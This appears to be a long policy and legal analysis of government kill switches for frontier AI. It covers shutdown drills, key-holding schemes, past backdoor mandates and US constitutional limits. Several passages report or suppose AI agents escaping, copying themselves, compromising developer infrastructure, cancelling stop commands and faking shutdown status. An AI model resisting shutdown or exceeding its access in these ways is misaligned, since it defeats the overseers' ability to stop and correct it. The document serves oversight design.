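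The drill should also count the copies missed. If the testers start 20 copies and the company stops 18, the remaining two could keep running and perhaps create more. The company can look for them by comparing the agents' own logs with records of network traffic and processor use, kept where the agents cannot change them. It should not rely on the agents' logs alone. The testers should give some copies extra credentials, because the copy most likely to survive is one with a means of access that nobody knew about.

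Measuring the services lost requires more care, because fully shutting down a popular model would cause the disruption the drill is meant to study. A developer could instead move a small share of its customers, with their consent, to an older model for an hour and record which tasks fail. It could rehearse the complete stop on a separate group of machines. A drill involving a whole data centre should reduce the load gradually, in agreement with the grid operator.

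Customers also need to prepare for a shutdown. Two security executives quoted by ITPro advise companies to list the AI models their essential processes depend on and to prepare a fallback for each. Smaller companies are the most exposed, since they often rely on a single provider. A hospital would need to use a drill to find out how many minutes it can go without the model before patients are at risk. Officials could then weigh the risk to patients against the danger of leaving the system on.

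The last measure is whether the company can restart safely. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops the immediate activity, from neutralising the threat, which must happen before anyone lifts containment. Otherwise the restart recreates the conditions that led to the escape, possibly with a dormant copy still on another device. Existing rules give little guidance on this. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found only seven with binding requirements to stop a system. None of them fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

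Anthropic restored its two models in stages after the June order. But after the security incident of 5 July, OpenAI resumed its evaluations before the people leading the response understood the earlier warning signs, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. A drill should therefore require the company to explain how the test agent got out, show that the route is closed, and have someone outside the team confirm this before anything starts again.

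## Should the government's own shutdown code be installed in the system?

Governments should probably not put their own shutdown code in a developer's system. The code would give attackers a new way into every system that contained it, and none of the published proposals would clearly require it. Officials have a better case for a switch that works without the developer's cooperation, because a company may refuse to stop its system or may have lost control of its own servers. But a cloud provider could often operate such a switch. If officials hold it themselves, several people should have to agree before anyone can use it.

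### Three designs

When Governor Newsom ordered work on an AI kill switch in September, he conceded that the phrase "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", as quoted in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. There are three main possibilities for who builds and controls it:

- The developer builds the switch and operates it. Officials may have the power to order its use, but the company's staff carry out the order.
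- The developer builds the switch and officials can trigger it. An agency could, for example, hold a secret digital key and use it to sign a stop command. The developer's servers would check the signature and stop inference without waiting for an employee.
- The state writes or supplies the code, and the developer has to install it.

Nobody knows how to build a dependable off switch into a model's weights, so the government's code would have to run in the software that distributes work among the developer's machines, or in the chips. It would need permission to stop the whole system, which means a mistake in the code could shut the system down by accident. In July 2024 the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to security software that had similarly deep access to its customers' computers. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and disrupted airlines and hospitals.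 Developers also change their software constantly, and an agency would have to test its code against each change, or the switch might stop working without anyone noticing.

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, is a U.S. House bill that would require only a switch that the developer builds and operates. The Department of Homeland Security would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but companies would still write their own code. The bill comes closest to direct government control where it lets the department identify accounts that the company must be able to suspend, even if the only risk is a breach of the company's own terms of service.

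Other proposals also leave companies in control of the switch. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he said companies, rather than the federal government, would be responsible for activating it. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill on 16 September, warning that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. ITPro reports that Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later.

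California's September order raised the idea that an independent organisation could continually check that the kill switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The state's November recommendations would have developers prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers. Independent testers would check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

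Three House members published an outline of a federal SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the outline includes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", which could mean either an order to the company or direct government control.

Controls in AI chips could go further, because the manufacturer could build them in before a developer bought the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) discusses chips that would need a regularly renewed licence to keep running. The issuer could stop a chip by not renewing its licence, even if the owner objected. But a chip cannot easily distinguish an escaped agent from a hospital's scheduling program, and chips already in use would lack the feature.

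Congress has considered a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which as introduced in 2025 would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. It would also have the Commerce Department study further measures, including ways to change how smuggled chips work. Even the discussion of such controls has made foreign buyers suspicious. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any.

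### Why the developer should not hold the only switch

A developer may be unwilling to stop its system because it would lose revenue while the system was off, and its managers may think officials are exaggerating the danger. H.R. 9917 would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so it might pay the fine while it challenged the order in court.

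A developer may also be too slow. An order has to reach the right person, who may want to consult a lawyer and then has to find an engineer, whereas a signed command could take effect in seconds. That speed would matter if officials learned of an attack first, perhaps from a victim, and could not reach the developer at night. It would not have helped in July, when the delay was in noticing the escape.

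The best argument for an outside switch is that the developer's own controls may be compromised. OpenAI has reported that in July its agents compromised parts of its infrastructure. A more capable agent could take over the accounts that administrators use to stop inference, cancel their commands and make their screens show that the system had stopped. A fine or court order would not help in that case, because the company would already be trying to shut the system down.

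But a government command sent to servers that the agent controlled would fail as well. The shutdown control has to be outside the compromised systems, and the government does not have to operate it. A cloud company already has such a control over the machines it rents to a developer. If a developer owns its data centres, the law could require a second control with separate staff and accounts.

The government can also take direct control without installing anything beforehand, as Australia's critical infrastructure law allows during a serious cyber incident. Sending specialists takes longer than triggering preinstalled code, and they would need the operator's passwords or physical access to the machines. But this approach leaves no permanent backdoor for someone else to find.

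### What happened when governments required access

Governments have long wanted companies to build official access into their products, usually so that police and intelligence agencies could read data or listen to calls. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government listen when it had legal authority. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators would need to identify the right key, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check.

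In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the check used a code of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could try forged blocks until the chip accepted one, then make encrypted calls that the government could not decode. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government soon gave up on the plan. The flaw helped the people the government most wanted to monitor, those willing to work to avoid monitoring. A shutdown switch might face an equally determined opponent, either a hostile operator or the model itself.

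Officials again called for access to encrypted data in the 2010s. Fifteen security experts, including Blaze, responded with *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2015). They argued that mandated access would force companies to abandon good practices such as deleting encryption keys after use, make systems more complex and therefore harder to secure, and concentrate valuable keys in places attackers would be sure to target. A shutdown switch would not require anyone to keep old encryption keys, but the warnings about complexity and concentrated targets apply to it fully.

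The paper also considers what would happen when other countries demanded the same access. If ten governments each held a key that could stop a model by itself, and each key had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one was stolen.

American wiretap law is closer to H.R. 9917. Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required telephone companies to build the ability to intercept a customer's calls under a lawful order. A company employee has to activate each wiretap, so the police cannot switch one on themselves.

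That did not keep intruders out. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several large American telecom companies. The hackers copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders, which could tell a foreign intelligence service whom the United States was investigating. China denied involvement. The hackers seem to have got in largely through ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, so the law probably did not cause the break-in, but it did ensure that the networks held something especially valuable to find.

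In 2004 and 2005, intruders activated wiretap software in Vodafone's Greek network and used it to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. Vodafone had not bought the full wiretap system. The software had come with an equipment upgrade, and the company did not know that anyone was using it.

Britain tried to impose a similar requirement in secret. In January 2025 the Home Office served Apple with a "technical capability notice", an order to build or maintain a means of access. News reports said it covered the encrypted cloud backups of users worldwide. The law barred Apple from revealing that the notice existed. In February Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption option from British customers rather than build a way around it. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new notice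 limited to British users.

The dispute left Apple's British customers with weaker protection than its customers elsewhere. Secrecy would be even harder to justify for a shutdown switch, because outside experts cannot find flaws in a mechanism they do not know about, and hospitals cannot plan for its use. A developer could also follow Apple's example by withdrawing its best model from the country that demanded the switch.

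In the United States, the constitutional objections would be different. The FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone raised the question of whether the government can force a company to write code. Installing government equipment on private property may also count as a taking.

### How stopping a model differs from reading its data

A spy could abuse a wiretap system for years without being noticed, but the shutdown of a popular model would be obvious within minutes. The developer could usually restart the model, whereas the loss of privacy from a stolen conversation can't be undone. The switch's designers can also limit it to a single command, "stop", so that it can't be used to read customers' requests, change the model or start it again.

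Officials would also use a shutdown key far less often than wiretap equipment. American judges approve more than 2,000 wiretaps in a typical year, so many people need regular access to the equipment. A shutdown key that officials might never need could stay in a safe, disconnected from any network. But people forget how to use equipment they rarely touch, so they would have to practise.

The greater danger is sabotage. A hostile government could trigger the shutdown code just as it attacked a power network, taking AI tools away from the people defending the network. A criminal could threaten to shut the system down and demand money. Attackers might also disable the code in advance, so that it failed when officials needed it.

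Industrial plants already face this problem. Feldgoise and colleagues mention the automatic safety systems that shut down refineries and chemical plants when conditions become dangerous. In 2017 attackers put malware into such a system at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Investigators think they may have wanted to disable the plant's protection before causing a dangerous accident. The attack also triggered emergency shutdowns, apparently by mistake, so the same intrusion could have kept the safety system from working and also made it stop the plant unnecessarily.

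Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because it could have created a single point of failure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the magazine that a mandated switch would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He was criticising H.R. 9917, but the objection is much stronger against a switch that officials control. Frontier developers can already stop their own models, so a law that makes them maintain and test that ability gives attackers little new to exploit. A remote government trigger adds a new network connection, new keys and new people to deceive.

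Australia has a legal test that could help separate these cases. Its Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets officials require technology companies to help police and intelligence agencies, including by building new capabilities. But officials may not demand a "systemic weakness", broadly one that affects a whole class of technology rather than selected devices or services connected with a particular person. Critics found the definition vague, and the ban protects things such as encryption and passwords rather than a service's continued operation.

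An ordinary stop control would probably pass this test because it doesn't weaken any encryption or password, but giving the government its own way into every frontier developer's administrative systems probably would not. A command that could suspend only one suspect's account might pass, although officials would still need a secure way to send it.

California's 2014 law on smartphone kill switches requires smartphones made since July 2015 and sold in the state to have a feature that makes a stolen phone useless to the thief. The phone's owner controls the feature and can decline it or reverse a lock. Officials who want to use it to cut off someone's service must follow a separate state law, which normally requires a court order.

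These switches seem to have reduced theft. In San Francisco, reported iPhone thefts fell by about 40% in the year after Apple introduced its version in 2013. But criminals have also used the switches for extortion. In 2014, attackers with stolen Apple passwords locked people's devices, mostly in Australia, and demanded money to unlock them.

The smartphone law is a good model for businesses that run AI agents, because a business wants to stop an agent that is harming it, just as a theft victim wants to lock a stolen phone. The law is a poorer model for frontier developers, who may want to keep a system running when it harms other people.

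### Requiring several keys

If a legislature still wants a switch the government can operate, it can reduce the danger by requiring several people to agree. For example, five people could each hold a different digital key, and the servers would accept a stop command only if at least three of them had signed it. Someone who stole one or two keys could not use them to stop the system.

As an illustration, assume that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given period, and that a thief who gets three or more of the five keys will misuse them. Assume also that officials can reach each key-holder 90% of the time in an emergency, and that all these chances are independent. There are ten ways to choose three keys out of five, so the chance that a thief gets exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the chances of four or five stolen keys gives about 0.12%. By the same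 method, officials have about a 99% chance of reaching at least three holders.

| Keys needed | Chance of misuse | Chance the switch is available |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 90% |
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59% |

Requiring any three of five keys is safer than relying on a single key, both against theft and against the switch being unavailable. Requiring all five would almost eliminate the risk from theft, but the switch would be unavailable about four times in ten. Issuing five keys that each work alone would be the worst choice for security, and a law could do this by accident if it gave several agencies their own switch.

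The real figures would be less favourable, because the risks would not be fully independent. All five holders might use the same brand of security device, with the same hidden flaw. A 1% chance that such a flaw exposed every key at once would raise the overall chance of misuse from 0.12% to about 1.1%. A power cut or telephone network failure could also make all the holders unreachable together. If three of them work for the same government, a president who can dismiss them may in effect hold three keys.

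Different organisations should therefore hold the keys, on different equipment and in different places. A developer, its cloud provider, a cybersecurity agency, a court and an independent evaluator could hold one each. They might still all rely in good faith on the same false report of an escape and stop a system that was working properly. An attacker who could change the software that checks the signatures would not need any keys, so that software should run on separate machines that neither the model nor its ordinary administrators can reach.

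None of this should make it harder for the developer to stop its own system. One engineer should be able to shut it down immediately. The three-key rule should apply only when outsiders want to override the company.

Drills would have to include the key-holders and the places where they keep the keys, because an emergency shutdown could not wait days for someone to open a stuck safe. The organisation that manages the internet's central address directory already relies on key-holders to protect its master signing key, and requires at least three of the seven at a site. In February 2020 it had to postpone a signing session for a few days because a safe would not open and a locksmith had to drill through the lock.

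## What limits does the US Constitution set?

The US Constitution probably allows compulsory testing, monitoring and shutdown of frontier models, if a statute authorises them and lets the developer object within a reasonable time. The main limits come from the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches; the Fifth, which protects property and requires fair procedure; and the First, which protects speech, which can include computer code. Courts have only begun to apply these amendments to AI developers, so most of the guidance comes from older cases about businesses such as junkyards, farms and coal mines.

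A president also needs legal authority to act, even if the order violates none of these amendments. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorisation from Congress, which had declined to authorise such seizures five years earlier. A president who shut down an AI model on his own authority would face the same objection, and bills that Congress had debated but not passed would not answer it.

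### Inspecting a developer

In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to inspect the employees-only area of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. A federal statute expressly allowed such inspections, but in Marshall v. Barlow's (1978) the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant.

That kind of warrant is fairly easy to get. Police who want to search for evidence of a crime need probable cause to think they will find it. A safety agency only has to show a judge specific evidence of a violation, or that it chose the business under a neutral inspection plan. After an escape, the agency would usually have such evidence. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced.

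Businesses in a "closely regulated" industry get less protection. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles and parts. A state law allowed the inspection, and the Court upheld it because the owner of such a business can expect less privacy. It set three conditions for inspections of this kind:

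- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- The regulation would not work properly if inspectors needed warrants.
- The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

For other businesses, the leading case is City of Los Angeles v. Patel. The city had made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show police their guest registers on demand. In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four, holding that a business must have a chance to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it has to comply, unless it consents or there is an emergency. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little thinks the ruling also narrows the exception for closely regulated industries.

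Patel still lets officials act quickly by issuing a subpoena without going to a judge first, and the business can object before it hands anything over. If the police suspect that a hotel will alter its register before the hearing, they can guard the register until then. An AI agency could similarly order a developer to preserve its logs immediately and let a judge decide afterwards whether officials may read them.

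The subpoenas in H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, could work this way. The bill's on-site inspections are easier to challenge. Under the bill, officials must verify that a company has obeyed a shutdown order, but the text does not mention a warrant or limit when officials may visit or what they may examine. A court would probably allow the inspections but require a warrant if the company refused entry.

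Officials can sometimes enter property without a warrant in an emergency. In Michigan v. Tyler (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that firefighters need no warrant to enter a burning building and may stay for a reasonable time to find the cause, but investigators who return weeks later do need one. By the same reasoning, officials could probably enter a data centre without a warrant while an AI agent running there was attacking hospitals, but they could not use that emergency to justify searching the developer's training records without a warrant a month later.

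### Is frontier AI a closely regulated industry?

The Supreme Court has recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. In Patel it refused to add hotels because they posed no comparable "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and because most of the rules for hotels also applied to many other businesses.

Lower courts have been more willing to call an industry closely regulated. In 2024, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a Kansas law that let inspectors enter a dog-training kennel without a warrant, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the kennel was closely regulated. The Animal Legal & Historical Center says the relevant factors include the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions have similar rules, and the threat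 the industry could pose.

Frontier AI would probably fail this test today, although it does well on the last factor. The state laws on frontier developers rely on reports and private audits rather than inspections by officials. Before the governor of Illinois signed that state's law, the law firm Akerman wrote that the industry had largely operated on voluntary commitments to regulate itself.

The government could answer that Burger does not require a long history of regulation. New York's rules for vehicle dismantlers were fairly recent, but the Court treated the business as a new branch of the junk and second-hand trade, which the state had regulated closely for many years. The government would find it hard to make the same argument about AI, because frontier models are a branch of software, and software as a whole has never been closely regulated. No court has decided the question.

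Congress could strengthen the case for treating AI development as a "closely regulated" industry, which the government can sometimes inspect without a warrant, by licensing developers and inspecting them regularly. But courts would be wary of letting a legislature remove a constitutional protection just by writing more rules. The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* warned that if New York's rules for vehicle dismantlers were enough to make a business closely regulated, few businesses would not qualify.

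Mine safety law would be a good model. The Supreme Court upheld it in Donovan v. Dewey (1981), partly because it requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year, which leaves them little room to single out an owner. If an owner refuses entry, the government has to go to court instead of forcing its way in.

### Collecting logs and live data

The closest precedent for live telemetry is a case about lobster boats. Maine requires lobstermen with federal permits to carry a device that transmits their boat's position whenever the boat is in the water. The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the rule as a reasonable search of a closely regulated industry, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025). The AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman* reports that the justices turned down an appeal on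 5 October 2026, which leaves the ruling in place but does not mean that they agree with it.

An AI developer would have good grounds to distinguish the lobster case. The Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026) notes that the fishermen had conceded that lobstering was closely regulated, so the court did not have to decide that. The devices transmit only a location, while an agent's records can contain passwords and customers' files. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could use the ruling to impose continuous tracking without a judge's approval or an end date. That slightly overstates the ruling, which covers only closely regulated industries, but it is a reason to be careful about which industries are classified that way.

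A rule that only requires developers to keep logs is easier to defend under the Constitution. Law.co describes an appeals court ruling on a law that requires gun dealers to record what happens on their premises. The majority rejected the argument that making a recording is a search even if the government has no access to it. It also found no taking of property and no violation of free speech, though one judge dissented. By this reasoning, a government could require a developer to keep its agents' logs for a year, and the Fourth Amendment would matter mainly when officials asked to see them.

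Customers have rights of their own in these records. In 2026 the Supreme Court decided Chatrie v. United States, in which police had used a warrant to make Google search for phones near a robbery. Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that obtaining this location history is a search, even if it covers only a short period and the customer has already shared the data with Google. The Supreme Court has not decided whether obtaining someone's conversations with an AI model is also a search. Such conversations can reveal far more than an hour of someone's movements, so it would be surprising if they got less protection.

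### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to get its pesticides registered, and the agency could publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

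The result depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted its data. It did between 1972 and 1978, so using or disclosing data from those years in breach of that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 the law gave companies notice that the agency might disclose some of the data. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after that, because it had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell a dangerous product.

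Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, expects AI companies to use this takings argument more than most companies do. Copyright and patents protect model weights poorly or not at all, so developers depend on secrecy, and they permanently lose a trade secret once it becomes public. The First Circuit is the only court to have struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, it rejected a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients, though the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

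The first AI developer to make this takings argument has failed so far. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A federal judge in California refused to suspend the law in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The case is on appeal. Mondaq adds that the takings claim may be stronger because the law also covers systems built before it existed.

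Confidential government testing seems much safer constitutionally than publication, because it does not destroy the developer's trade secrets. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization. Demanding a copy of the weights is more doubtful, since the government would then possess the company's most valuable asset instead of just examining it. Testing on the developer's premises would avoid most of the problem.

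Congress might also follow Monsanto and make disclosure a condition of selling a model. Developers would cite Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins is not a special benefit the government can grant in exchange for part of a grower's crop. The Court distinguished Monsanto on the ground that pesticides, unlike raisins, are dangerous. A model that can break into other companies' servers seems closer to a pesticide in that respect.

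A successful takings claim usually leads to compensation rather than an order blocking the law. Musser recommends that new laws include a way to claim compensation, such as the arbitration process in Monsanto, because the Massachusetts statute failed partly for lack of one.

### Government code on a company's servers

A law requiring developers to install the state's own shutdown code would raise a different takings problem. New York law once required landlords to let cable television companies install equipment on their buildings, normally for a single payment of $1. In Loretto v. Teleprompter (1982), a case about cables and small metal boxes on the roof of an apartment building, the Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation of property is a taking, even if it is small and benefits the public. The Court left the amount of compensation to the state.

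The Court distinguished the cable from equipment that a landlord must provide but owns and controls, such as a smoke detector. The shutdown control that H.R. 9917 would require resembles the smoke detector, because the developer would write, own and operate it. Code that the state supplied, and that the developer could not remove or change, would look much more like the cable.

Code is stored on physical machines and uses some of their capacity, and the Supreme Court confirmed in Horne that the rule against physical takings covers movable property as well as land. But the comparison is still imperfect, because a small program does not keep the owner from using the rest of the machine, and a technician can delete it in seconds. A court might treat the requirement as ordinary regulation of how the company runs its computers. It would then apply a looser test, weighing the economic loss, the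 owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

Government access to a company's servers may be better compared to a right of entry onto land. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court considered a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The organisers left nothing behind, but the Court held by six to three that the rule was a taking because it removed the owners' right to keep people out. An official who can send commands to a company's servers at any time has a similar right, even if the code that allows this takes up almost no space.

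Cedar Point includes an exception for health and safety inspections. The government may require access as a condition of a licence or permit if the access is related and proportionate to the risk. The Court gave inspections of nuclear material as one example. Visits by evaluators would probably qualify if developers needed a licence, and may qualify without one. A remote off switch is harder to call an inspection, because its purpose is to control the machines rather than to check whether they are safe.

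No court has decided whether installed code is a taking. If it is, the compensation owed might be very small, as it was for the cable equipment on Loretto's roof. A company could claim much more for the security risk or for revenue lost when officials used the shutdown switch, but Musser notes that the government does not always have to pay for property it takes in an emergency.

### Apple's refusal in 2016

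The best-known attempt to make an American company write code for the government ended without a ruling on whether the Constitution allows it. After a mass shooting killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of the attackers had used for work. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes.

On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone by creating software that would switch off the phone's erase function, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the act to uphold an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers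 a suspect dialled.

Apple refused and asked the judge to withdraw the order. It said the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, and that the software could endanger other customers if it leaked or if more courts demanded it. Apple mainly argued that Congress had never given judges this power. It also argued that forcing it to write code was compelled speech under the First Amendment and violated due process. The government replied that it wanted help with a single phone, and that the phone's owner, the attacker's employer, had agreed to the search.

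A second case was under way in Brooklyn, where investigators wanted Apple to unlock a drug dealer's iPhone. The magistrate judge ruled for Apple on 29 February. He found that the All Writs Act did not authorize such an order, especially since Congress had considered requiring this kind of help and had not done so. He therefore did not need to decide the First Amendment question.

Neither case reached an appeals court. The day before the California hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone, and a week later it dropped its request. In April someone gave investigators the passcode to the Brooklyn phone, so the government withdrew that case too.

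A judge might be more willing to use the All Writs Act against the developer of an escaped agent than against Apple, because courts consider how closely a company is connected with the matter, and a developer is much closer to its own agent than Apple was to a customer's phone. But the act only supports powers the court already has, such as enforcing a warrant, so a judge could not use it to create a general duty to shut systems down. H.R. 9917 would create that duty by statute. A developer could then no longer use Apple's best argument and would be left with the constitutional claims that neither judge decided.

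### Code, reports and model outputs as speech

American courts treat computer code as speech, at least when someone publishes it. The Sixth Circuit said in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The program conveyed ideas to people who could read it and also performed a function when run, and the government could regulate the function more freely than the ideas.

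A shutdown capability is on the functional side of that line. The law would require only that inference stop, however the code was written and whatever its developers thought of it. Developers could reply, as Apple did, that every line of code involves choices by the people who write it, and that being forced to write something is worse than being told not to publish it. But accepting that argument would cast doubt on many ordinary rules, including the duty of telephone companies to build wiretap functions into their networks, so it seems unlikely to defeat a requirement that developers build their own shutdown switch.

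Compulsory reports raise a more serious First Amendment issue because they consist of statements. The judge in the xAI case treated the training-data summary as commercial speech, since it helps customers choose between products. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. The test he chose requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to win. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *x.AI LLC v. Bonta* argues on appeal for a less demanding test for laws that require disclosure of accurate facts about commercial products.

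A confidential incident report is harder to describe as information for customers, but it burdens speech less because the company does not have to tell the public anything. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington relied on that difference when it upheld a requirement that investment firms file confidential reports with the financial regulator. A law that requires a developer to report which systems an agent entered is therefore safer from a constitutional challenge than one that makes the developer publish its opinion of how dangerous its models are.

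Shutting down a public model could also restrict speech, if the First Amendment protects what a model writes. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, argues that the amendment leaves states little room to act, and that most current proposals to restrict AI would fail because they target content. But Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the companies' position. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

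A shutdown after an escape could probably survive a First Amendment challenge even if Barthold is right about outputs. In Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the state was acting against conduct unrelated to them. Breaking into a server is likewise conduct, even if an agent produces text in the process.

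The argument is weaker when officials object to a model's answers. In June, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic partly over a prompt that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Explaining a vulnerability to a person looks much more like speech. The Supreme Court also confirmed in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024) that officials may not use a lawful power to punish a company for its opinions. A developer that had just criticised the government could ask a court whether a shutdown order was retaliation.

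### Shutting down first and holding the hearing later

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without "due process of law", and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. Due process normally requires notice and some kind of hearing beforehand. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court said that courts should decide how much procedure is enough by weighing the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including its interest in avoiding delay.

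In an emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing. In North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908), city officials ordered a company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, and blocked deliveries to and from its warehouse when it refused. The Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy dangerous food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue for damages afterwards if the food had been sound. A mistaken AI shutdown would usually do less permanent harm than destroying sound food, since the company could restart a preserved model.

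Coal mining provides a closer parallel. A 1977 law required federal inspectors to order an immediate stop to surface mining when it created an imminent danger to the public or a threat of serious environmental harm. Mine owners argued that they should have a hearing first. In Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the orders because protecting the public justified acting quickly and the owners could get prompt review. An owner could ask the interior secretary for temporary relief, and the secretary had to answer within five days.

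H.R. 9917 also gives the homeland security secretary five days to answer a company's petition, so the period alone is unlikely to make the bill unconstitutional. A company that took the full 48 hours allowed for petitioning might wait seven days in all. A developer that earns $40 billion a year in revenue would take in about $770 million in that time. Losing that much would be serious, but a court would weigh the loss against the danger of letting an escaped system run for another week.

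The mining law had three other safeguards that H.R. 9917 lacks. It required a present danger, while under H.R. 9917 even a minor past incident is enough. A mining order expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing, but a shutdown order has no end date. The mining law also required an answer to the owner's request, whereas the secretary can reject a developer's petition by not responding.

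A developer ordered to shut down a system under H.R. 9917 could invoke Barry v. Barchi (1979). In that case, New York had suspended a harness racing trainer after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court allowed the suspension before a hearing but found the procedure unconstitutional because it did not guarantee the trainer a prompt hearing afterwards. H.R. 9917 does not provide for any hearing on a shutdown order. The developer could appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which could suspend the order while it considered the case but has no deadline to decide it.

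Courts would therefore probably uphold the bill's procedure in a real emergency, such as an agent still attacking other companies, but might well reject its use for a long shutdown over a minor or finished incident. A judge could block that particular shutdown without striking down the whole law.

The companion FRONTIER Act is stronger on this point because it requires an imminent catastrophic risk and guarantees a hearing, though a company might go 45 days without an ordinary appeal to a judge. In FDIC v. Mallen (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that a suspended bank president could wait up to 90 days for a decision. But a grand jury had already indicted him, so an independent body had found some basis for the suspension. No outside body would have checked the evidence against an AI developer before its 45 days began.

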